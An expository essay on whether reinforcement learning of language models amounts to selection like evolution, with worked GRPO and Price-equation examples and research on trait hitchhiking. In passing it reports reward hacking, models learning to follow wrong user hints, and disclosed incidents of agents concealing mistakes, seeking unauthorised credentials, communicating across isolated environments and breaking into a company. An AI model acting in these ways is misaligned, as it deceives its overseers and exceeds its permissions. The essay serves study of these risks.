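# Training advanced AI by selection: the comparison with evolution, its critics, and the case for reinforcement learning

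## Reinforcement learning, natural selection and the comparison between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer model. The model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because the organisms that carry them leave more descendants. Both look like selection, in which some variants become more common because of how they score or reproduce, and writers have compared them since at least 1950. The comparison matters more now that developers rely on RL to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because people cite what evolution produced as evidence of what RL will produce.

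### How developers build a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities, and training is the search for good parameter values. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes the general method as defining a cost function that measures how badly the model fits the data, then tuning the parameters to reduce the cost. The usual way to tune them is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction calculated to reduce the cost.

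Pre-training comes first. It reduces the model's error in predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. To predict a chemistry textbook well, a model has to capture some chemistry, so it learns a good deal of knowledge as well as grammar. But the resulting model imitates text, which is only loosely connected with being useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

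Their remedy was RL from human feedback, which they applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The reward model's output served as the reward, the number that training assigns to an attempt, and RL adjusted the language model to raise it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The selection criterion, meaning whatever decides which variants become more common, was the reward model's estimate of what a contractor would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result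 fitted the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not any broader notion of "human values".

RL with verifiable rewards checks an answer instead of estimating how good it is. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a form in which the reward is 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known one or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero from a base model, skipping the human demonstrations. It rewarded only a correct final answer and a fixed format, not the reasoning in between. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, with passages that checked and revised earlier lines. DeepSeek called this "self-evolution", which slightly overstates the result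 because pre-training had already exposed the base model to plenty of human reasoning, although the RL itself did not show it any worked solutions.

DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure without doing the intended task. It did use them to train the final R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check, so one model can be trained with both kinds of RL.

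Some checkable tasks still do not suit RL, because it needs many attempts at the same task. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI systems have improved so slowly at operating ordinary websites, when a program can easily verify that an order went through. One reason he gives is that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but cannot send a thousand agents through the same checkout on a live shop.

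### One step, with eight attempts

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces RL to sampling, evaluating and updating. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for R1, adds a comparison among the samples in a group. Suppose the task is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 respectively, which is 23.

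The model writes eight separate attempts. They differ because the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the computer picks outputs at random according to those probabilities. (DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per question for R1 and 64 in the earlier work, but this example uses eight to keep the arithmetic short.) A program compares each final answer with the correct answer, 23. Two attempts match and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

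Each attempt then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards differ):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. What counts is how an attempt compares with its neighbours, so the same correct answer earns more when the others are poor:

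| Correct attempts out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (none) |

When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *RePO* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of GRPO, and it causes problems on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all eight attempts will fail about 92% of the time.

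Finally, gradient descent changes all the parameters slightly, making the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely in their contexts and the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers these probabilities. Training limits the change in two ways. It caps how much a single update can gain by shifting the probability of any one output, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference policy, which is an earlier copy of the model. The eight attempts are not used again, and the next step starts from the changed parameters. Each step of R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total.

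In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If one of the two successful attempts made a pointless detour or guessed 23, the update makes the detour or the guess more likely, along with everything else in that attempt. Over many steps, the updates to a detour that is equally common in failures and successes should cancel out, but a lucky guess that keeps being rewarded will continue to be reinforced.

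The reward need never appear in the text the model receives. In the step above, it is used only to calculate the update, so a model can go through the whole process without representing a reward, let alone wanting one. Whether some models come to represent or want reward anyway is an empirical question.

### What natural selection requires

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that offspring tend to inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. For example, a drought on an island may leave finches with mostly hard seeds to eat. If some birds have deeper beaks, deep-beaked parents tend to have deep-beaked chicks, and a deeper beak cracks more seeds and so feeds more chicks, then the average beak deepens over the generations, though no bird aims at this. If beak depth depended only on what a chick ate, the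 average would not keep deepening, because the survivors' chicks would start again from the old average.

These conditions are not specific to genes or even organisms, which is why people apply them elsewhere. An RL run clearly has variation, which comes from random sampling, and differences in success. Heredity and reproduction are harder to identify, because the eight attempts leave no offspring and one set of parameters persists throughout.

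Biologists call success in this process fitness. Counting only an organism's own offspring is incomplete, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Inclusive genetic fitness therefore measures how far an organism spreads its genes through both its own offspring and its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by how close each relative is. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own and so helps its full sister raise three more than she could alone. The bird shares half its genes with its own chick and, on average, a quarter with each of its sister's. It loses 1/2 and gains 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so an inherited tendency to help in such circumstances is likely to spread. People arguing about AI usually treat inclusive genetic fitness as evolution's counterpart to the reward in reinforcement learning.

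### Where AI development selects

The RL step selects among outputs within one training run. Developers also select outputs in a cruder way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek did this midway through making R1. DeepSeek had the model generate candidate answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 samples, and trained the model to imitate the mixture. This procedure discards the rejected answers without directly training the model against them.

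Between runs, the variants are whole models, or checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters at some stage of training. A developer tests several designs or settings and continues with the one that does best. Hanada warns against the common mistake of picking the winner by its score on the final test, because this fits the choice to that test and the score is then no longer a guide to performance on new data. Something like heredity is also easier to find at this level. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, started its model Composer 2.5 from the parameters of a checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, and spent 85% of the compute on further training and RL. DeepSeek passed on R1's abilities differently, by using its reasoning to train smaller models.

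Products then compete for customers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, examined business use of OpenAI's models across 19 kinds of department. Use grew faster where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of work tasks, but the correlation was only 0.34, and OpenAI grants that benchmarks leave much of the pattern unexplained. So the market also selects, but on a criterion that overlaps only partly with the tests developers use to choose between checkpoints. A trait, meaning a measurable property such as a habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken hint, could become less common under selection by an automatic answer-checker and more common under selection by raters or paying customers. Anyone who claims that training selects for a trait therefore has to specify the level of selection.

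### From Turing's child machine to arguments about AI risk

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) closes with a plan for building a thinking machine that already included both selection between machines and reward within one. Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then to educate it. Since nobody could expect a good "child machine" at the first attempt, an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. In his comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped that this process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of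 a mutation to cure it.

The education Turing described was close to RL. A reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He added that these definitions don't assume that the machine has feelings. He also noticed that if a teacher has no other channel, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the teacher can pass on. His example was a child who has to discover a poem by guessing, is hit for each wrong guess, and ends up very sore. Similarly, the eight attempts at the remainder problem yield only eight yes-or-no verdicts, however many pages the model wrote. Turing therefore wanted additional "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders, and pre-training on text arguably fills much of that role today. He also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening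 inside the pupil.

Turing drew on evolution to design machines, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner later used it to explain the behaviour of animals and people. Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which behaviour with rewarding consequences becomes more frequent. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981) he grouped it with natural selection and the evolution of cultures under a single causal mode, which he thought existed only in living things "or in machines made by living things". On this view, a behaviour is explained by the past consequences of similar behaviour, without appeal to a purpose. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 4* assigns natural selection to biology, operant conditioning to psychology and cultural evolution to anthropology, and adds that only operant conditioning happens fast enough to watch from moment to moment. Some later behavioural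 scientists took the comparison quite literally. Simon and Hessen's *Selection as a Domain-General Evolutionary Process* argues that learning is an evolutionary process in its own right. This claim is about how organisms learn, and it leaves open whether gradient descent on a neural network belongs in the same class.

Writers on AI risk have drawn a conclusion from the comparison that Skinner did not. Evolution selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness and produced people who care about other things, so training that selects for reward may produce systems with aims that nobody chose. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) lays out the structure of the comparison in order to reject it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities.) In this structure, an outer algorithm, evolution or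 gradient descent, searches for an inner one, the brain or the finished model. The outer algorithm does the real design work, and the humans in charge don't understand the result. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the programmers' code and a lifetime of learning to a training run, which gives engineers the role that evolution had.

### Why the comparison matters in 2026

For some years, AI progress came mostly from pre-training. OpenAI scaled it up by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which describes a massive shift since then towards large amounts of RL on top of a pre-trained model. Evidence from outside the laboratories is fragmentary. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that Scale AI,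 which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's post-training, the stages after pre-training, used more compute than pre-training its base model, though Cursor specialises in one kind of task.

The trend may not continue steadily. OpenAI published its own measurements of pre-training progress in late 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on these measurements, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. The same measurements show pre-training improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Small-scale research on how best to divide compute between pre-training and RL is also mixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*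 (2026), the best share for RL in a model of 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises at first and then falls, and pre-training takes the largest share throughout.

Developers have begun to report agents that exceed their authority. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, they included models concealing mistakes, seeking credentials they had no permission to use, and communicating between supposedly isolated environments. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Hindustan Times traced that break-in to RL with verifiable rewards. It quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who explained that the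 model tries a task many times, and whenever it reaches the right place "the path that they took gets reinforced", even if that path gamed the tests. The eight attempts show that this mechanism is real, but its role in the break-in is inferred from how such models learn, without a comparison to a model that learned another way.

Arguments about training by selection often conflate three questions. The first is whether RL is literally a form of selection. Mathematical tools for studying evolution apply to it at least in part. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from population genetics, to track traits through RL, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a standard equation of evolutionary game theory from an idealised reward-minus-average update. The second question is what selection produces.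 Training selects for reward, but it does not follow that the resulting system wants reward, or wants anything. The third question is whether it is wise to rely on selection to build powerful systems. Showing that RL is selection would not settle this, since farmers have selected crops for thousands of years with little danger to anyone, and a process quite unlike evolution could still be a reckless way to build a machine.

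## Whether reinforcement learning is a form of selection

The eight attempts in a GRPO step leave no offspring, so anyone who calls RL a form of selection has to specify what becomes more or less common. The most workable answer is the model's outputs. At any point in training, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. These probabilities can be treated as frequencies in a population of prompt-and-answer pairs, and a training step changes them. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how such a change affects the average of any trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer of the University of Cambridge, derives the same equation for a model in training.

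### The Price equation for a model in training

A single training step changes the probability of an output a from p(a) to p′(a). (Strictly, a stands for a prompt together with an answer.) The ratio w(a) = p′(a)/p(a) corresponds to relative fitness in biology. It is 2 if the output became twice as likely and 0.5 if it became half as likely. The average of w over the old probabilities is always 1, because the new probabilities sum to 1.

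Now choose any trait and give each output a score s(a) for it, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average trait level before the step, T, is E[s], the average of s under the old probabilities. The average afterwards uses the new probabilities and, in case the step also alters the scores themselves, the new scores s + Δs. Replacing p′ with p × w expresses both averages in terms of the old probabilities:

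$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w(s+\Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[ws] - \mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

Since E[w] = 1, the E[s] in the middle equals E[w]E[s]. And E[ws] − E[w]E[s] is the covariance of w and s, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait became more likely. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait between "parent" and "offspring", such as finch chicks having shallower beaks than their parents. Transmission is zero for a trait of the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait of the model's internal activity, because the same text may produce different activity after an update.

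Suppose that 40% of a model's answers restate the question before solving it. Each answer earns a reward of either 1 or 0, and those that restate the question earn a 1 in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the rest. Suppose too that training only reweights outputs in proportion to reward. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. After the reweighting, answers that restate the question make up 0.32/0.62, or about 51.6%, of the total, a rise of about 11.6 percentage points.

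The covariance gives the same figure. The average w is 0.8/0.62 ≈ 1.29 among answers that restate the question and 0.5/0.62 ≈ 0.81 among the others. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in average w, which here is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.484 ≈ 0.116. Selection needs variation because if every answer restated the question, or none did, the product of the two shares would be zero, and selection could not change the trait's share however large the rewards.

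This calculation gives the same result whether restating the question helps the model reach the right answer or merely tends to appear in answers that are good for other reasons. In the second case, restating the question becomes more common without improving the answers, an effect called trait hitchhiking.

### Traits that the reward does not mention

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer began with a policy small enough to calculate exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. The researchers also randomly assigned a trait to some answers, with a chosen degree of correlation between the trait and quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common where the correlation was positive and less common where it was negative, although the rule for giving rewards was the same in every setting and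 did not depend on the trait. The simulation illustrates that correlation with quality is enough to change how common a trait is. The change calculated from the Price equation matched the true change, as it had to, because the equation is an identity and a finite table allows exact sums.

The next test used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. It was given arithmetic questions with four options, and each question came with a suggested answer. For (36 + 22) × 6, for example, the prompt said that "another person" had picked option D. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

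The researchers measured deference to the user on 512 further questions, using two different wrong hints for each. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another wrong answer. By the end of training, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while changing the hint had almost no effect in the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions. The researchers computed the Price estimate from how each update changed the probabilities of sampled responses, and it finished within 0.033 of the directly measured change in every condition.

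This trait probably did not hitchhike in the way the simulated one did. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time contains no information, but following one that is right half the time doubles the score of a model that would otherwise guess. Following hints therefore helped the model earn reward during training, and it became harmful only in the evaluation, where all the hints were wrong. The paper's biological example has a similar problem. The paper presents the male long-tailed widowbird's tail, which is about half a metre long, as a sign of fitness that does not itself produce descendants. But in the field study it cites, by Malte Andersson, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so the tail probably did help. Whether or not the trait hitchhiked, a developer who looked only at the reward function would not have predicted deference.

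In the last experiment, the researchers tracked features inside a model during RL. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They applied one with 32,768 features to layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and followed 15 of them through 20 steps of RL on school-level mathematics problems. Five had the strongest positive correlation with reward at the start, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five controls had almost none. The positive ones generally rose, the negative ones generally fell, and the controls stayed near their initial levels overall. The Price estimate matched the change at each step with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect for both.

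For this test the researchers trained only the layers after layer 12, so a given text produced the same features before and after an update. This made the transmission term zero by design. The term was also zero in the other two experiments, because the traits belonged to the text. So the selection half of the equation has been tested to some extent on language models, but the transmission half has not. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer accept that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. An auditor tracking an internal sign of deception through a full training run, for example, would have to work out whether the deception had changed or only the model's way of representing it.

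### Explaining a change and forecasting one

The Price equation cannot predict on its own where training will lead, because w is known only after the update. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes it as an accounting mechanism. Forecasting a whole run would also require a rule for how the covariance changes as the model changes. Such a rule would not be trivial, since the internal features levelled off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving. Their correlation with reward at the start gave the direction of their change but not its size.

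Researchers have had more success forecasting the parameters themselves. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant component of the parameter update recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance, and that this component changes almost linearly over training. Both findings held across eight models and seven algorithms. By extrapolating from an early stretch of training, the researchers sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the performance. In principle, a developer could measure the extrapolated model's traits before training reaches that point. But these figures concern reasoning performance, and researchers would need separate tests to show that the method also predicts flattery or dishonesty.

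Another gap is that real training applies several pressures at once, and a single covariance can hide pressures that work in opposite directions. In the simple case where training reweights outputs in proportion to reward, the contributions are easy to separate because covariances add. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a bonus of 0.2 for short answers, and only 10% of the restating answers are short, against 60% of the others. The average reward is now 0.70. The reward for correctness raises the share of restating answers by 10.3 percentage points and the bonus lowers it by 3.4, so the share rises from 40% to 46.9%.

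Real updates are not proportional to reward, so separating the pressures is harder. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for doing this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, developed it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers report verifying the decomposition empirically across RL pipelines and models. They also argue that measurements would give common ground to a debate that so far consists mostly of qualitative arguments about what RL encourages. That description of the debate seems right. The broader agenda is Apollo's own, and the co-authors elsewhere do not necessarily share it.

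### Four ways to turn scores into changes

The Price equation does not specify how an algorithm produces the fitness w, and the methods people call evolutionary differ from each other in how they do this about as much as they differ from RL.

| Method | What it tries | How it uses the scores | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | A population of candidates | Copies high scorers with random changes, often mixing two parents | The new population |
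| Evolution strategy | Random variations on one set of parameters | Moves the parameters towards the better variations | One set of parameters |
| Replicator dynamics | Every type, in proportion to its frequency | Makes types with above-average scores more frequent | The frequencies |
| Policy gradient | Outputs sampled from one model | Changes the parameters to make better outputs likelier | One set of parameters |

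A genetic algorithm is the closest to biology, with parents, offspring and mutations. An evolution strategy, despite its name, has no lasting population. It starts from parameters θ, makes N copies with random noise ε of size σ added, and scores each copy. If F is the score of a copy and η sets the size of the step, then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

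In evolution strategies, the algorithm sums the noise added to each copy of the model, giving more weight to noise that led to a good score, and then discards the copies. *Improving LLM Metacognition Through Evolution Strategies* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models, so it isn't confined to toy problems.

Policy gradient is the family of methods to which GRPO belongs. Its basic rule looks very similar:

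$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i)$$

Here A is the advantage of an output, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that would make that output more likely. Both rules add up directions weighted by success. An evolution strategy varies the parameters at random and uses those changes as its directions, whereas a policy gradient varies the outputs at random and calculates the direction for each one.

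Even ordinary natural selection can amount to climbing a gradient. Imagine a population of models whose parameters cluster tightly around an average, with the same small variance σ² in every direction. Let each model leave copies in proportion to its fitness f, and let the trait in the Price equation be the parameters themselves. Over such a small range fitness is nearly a straight slope, so the covariance works out as

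$$\Delta\bar\theta = \text{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,\theta\right) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar f}\,\nabla f(\bar\theta)$$

The population's average moves in the direction in which fitness increases fastest, although no individual calculates that direction. This approximation depends on small variations and a stable measure of fitness. It fails if the population is spread over several fitness peaks or if the organisms change each other's environment. Where it holds, "evolution selects, gradient descent calculates" describes two ways to arrive at roughly the same movement.

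Others have generalised this link. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer cite Lee Altenberg's 1995 use of the Price equation for genetic algorithms, and a 2025 paper in which Steven Frank uses it to put a range of learning and optimisation algorithms into one mathematical framework. Biologists have also applied ideas from learning theory to selection. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) analyse selection as a learning process by which a population gains information about its environment. They measure its inefficiency by "regret", a concept from learning theory that they use to compare the fitness of lineages. They tested their bounds on experimental populations and conclude that selection is asymptotically optimal for the basic problem that evolving populations face. This is good reason to call natural selection a kind of learning, but it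 doesn't follow that every learning algorithm is a kind of selection.

### Replicator dynamics and the ordinary gradient step

Replicator dynamics is the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. The frequency of each type grows at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward:

$$\frac{dp(a)}{dt} = p(a)\,\bigl[r(a) - \bar r\bigr]$$

Dividing both sides by p(a) shows that the logarithm of p(a) grows at the rate r(a) − r̄. The average r̄ is the same for every type, so it cancels when one compares two of them, and the ratio of their frequencies changes only with the difference in their rewards. If the rewards stay fixed for a time η, the solution is

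$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}}$$

Reweighting outputs by the exponential of their reward is therefore exactly the same as running replicator dynamics for a time η. The same formula solves a common problem in RL, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. A perfectly flexible model that solved this problem at every step would follow the replicator equation.

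An ordinary gradient step does something slightly different. A language model produces a score, or logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose for simplicity that each complete output has its own logit. Replicator dynamics adds η × (r(a) − r̄) to the logit. Gradient ascent on the average reward adds

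$$\Delta \ell(a) = \eta\,p(a)\,\bigl[r(a) - \bar r\bigr]$$

Because of the extra factor p(a), training adjusts common outputs faster than rare ones. The factor arises because a common output is sampled more often and so gets more updates.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose a model has two correct answers to a question, A with a probability of 70% and B with 10%, and gives a wrong answer C the other 20% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With η = 1, one step gives:

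| Answer | Reward | Before | After replicator dynamics | After a gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| C | 0 | 20% | 8.4% | 15.8% |

Under replicator dynamics, A and B keep their ratio of seven to one, and both become more probable while C becomes less so. Under the gradient step, B's probability falls even though B is correct and its reward is above average, because A's logit rises much faster. The biological equivalent would be a well-adapted type declining only because it was rare. The natural gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, removes the extra factor and restores replicator dynamics. *Trait Hitchhiking* credits a 2022 paper by Reilly Raab, Luca de Alfaro and Yang Liu with connecting the two.

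Neither column of the table describes actual training exactly, because a real language model has no separate logit for each complete answer, and its training includes limits on each update and penalties for drifting. The comparison does show that RL can favour an output for being common as well as for scoring well, an effect that replicator dynamics leaves out.

### What the starting model makes possible

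Selection can only amplify patterns that appear in the sampled attempts. The mathematics assumes an infinite population, in which even the rarest type is always present. Under that assumption, a trait with a one-in-a-million share passes half of all outputs after about 30 rounds if its odds improve by a factor of 1.6 per round, as they did in the worked example. R1-Zero's training, by contrast, drew 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. If the probabilities stayed at their starting values, a pattern that appears once in a million attempts would turn up about five times in the whole run, and one that appears once in a billion would probably never turn up.

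The properties of the pre-trained model therefore matter for what RL produces. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model of RL to study the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning the alignment-relevant properties a model already has when heavy RL begins. It illustrates, among other ideas, a rich-get-richer dynamic. The extra factor p(a) in the gradient step is one source of such a dynamic. If two ways of reasoning earn equal reward, the one that pre-training made more common can crowd out the other, and a developer cannot determine which one that is from the reward function alone.

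A pattern that is rare at the start of training could still win under RL. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when RL selects for reasoning about reward, as opposed to habits that score well without any thought of reward. Such reasoning is less likely to win when its starting probability is lower, but more diverse training tasks can make up for this. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. Diversity probably helps because a habit suited to one kind of task earns nothing on the others, while a general way of reasoning can earn reward on all of them. These results come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of a trained system.

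There is also evidence that pre-training leaves a lot of useful variation close to the model's existing parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the region around pre-trained weights is dense with models that are experts at different tasks. Its algorithm, RandOpt, makes random changes to a pre-trained model's parameters, tests how well each version performs, and combines the predictions of the versions it selects. Such a simple search would be hopeless from a random starting point, since almost no small change to a random network makes it good at anything.

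The limit also moves during training. A model will almost never produce the same long answer twice, but parts of long answers recur, such as checking a line of algebra. Once RL has made checking one line common, an answer that checks every line becomes likely enough for RL to amplify. Repeated selection can therefore produce outputs that the original model would almost never have written. Whether these outputs show new abilities or only more reliable use of old ones is a separate dispute.

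### Breeding dogs that sit

Some writers on AI safety go further and claim that RL selects rather than incentivises, or that models don't really "get" reward at all. Suppose someone wants dogs that sit on command. They could give a dog a biscuit each time it sits. The dog would come to expect the biscuit, and might ignore the command when it isn't hungry. Or they could tell a hundred untrained dogs to sit, breed only from those that do, and repeat this for many generations. If readiness to sit is partly hereditary, this will produce dogs that sit, even though no dog was given anything for sitting or needs to know the breeder's rule. On this view, RL resembles the breeding, and it is a mistake to think the model works for reward the way the first dog works for its biscuit.

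The comparison with breeding correctly describes how the reward enters training, since the reward in the remainder problem went to the algorithm that changes the parameters and not to the model. It is less convincing as a description of the change itself. A breeder leaves each dog as it was and waits for different dogs to be born, whereas RL slightly alters the network that made the attempts, and that same network goes on to the next task. In this respect RL is closer to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, and so to Skinner's operant conditioning, which also changes the animal whose behavior was rewarded.

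An incentive differs from mere selection because it works through anticipation. A bonus motivates employees before they receive it because they expect it. A language model can also act on something like an expectation. Its training data includes a good deal about how developers train and test models, and a coding task may well include the tests that will decide the score. If attempts that take the likely grading into account score better, RL will make such attempts more common. Similarly, a breeder who tested the dogs under many different conditions might end up with dogs that watch the breeder's face for cues. Selection can therefore produce a system that responds to incentives. The fact that RL selects is a good reason not to assume that every trained model wants reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will.

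### Objections to calling it selection

One objection is that evolution works on many organisms at once, while RL edits a single model. *Neural Thickets* shows that a population of models is possible, but standard RL doesn't keep one. A defender can reply that selection may happen within a single individual. The immune system, for example, produces varied antibodies semi-randomly, and the cells whose antibodies match an invader multiply. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use this example to argue that Darwinian processes can operate within one lifetime. They also review hypotheses that something similar happens in the brain, but admit that these are unproven.

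The reply is only partly convincing, because immune cells copy themselves and answers to mathematics problems do not. Unlike an organism, which carries the genes it passes on, an answer contains none of the parameters that produced it. Selection among outputs therefore directly explains changes in how often a model does something, but it explains the mechanism inside only indirectly, because many different mechanisms could produce the same outputs. Anyone using the comparison to predict a model's motives also needs an argument for which of these mechanisms the model has.

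Critics also object that natural mutations are blind, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each parameter. Hamidi and Deacon compare this contrast to the one between Darwin and Lamarck. They place methods that follow an objective on Lamarck's side and random variation on Darwin's, where a variant only has to meet a minimal criterion, such as surviving long enough to reproduce. They also mention a distinction between "instructional" and "selectional" theories of learning, in which selection requires solutions to exist before the encounter with the problem.

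RL is partly selectional and partly instructional. When a model samples eight answers, the reward doesn't influence the sampling and is only used to score the results, so this step is selectional. The parameter update is instructional because it is calculated from those scores. Pre-training is more thoroughly instructional, since the training text supplies the correct next token whether or not the model would have produced it. Calculating the update makes RL much faster than a blind search through billions of parameters, but the calculation still depends on scores for answers the model sampled.

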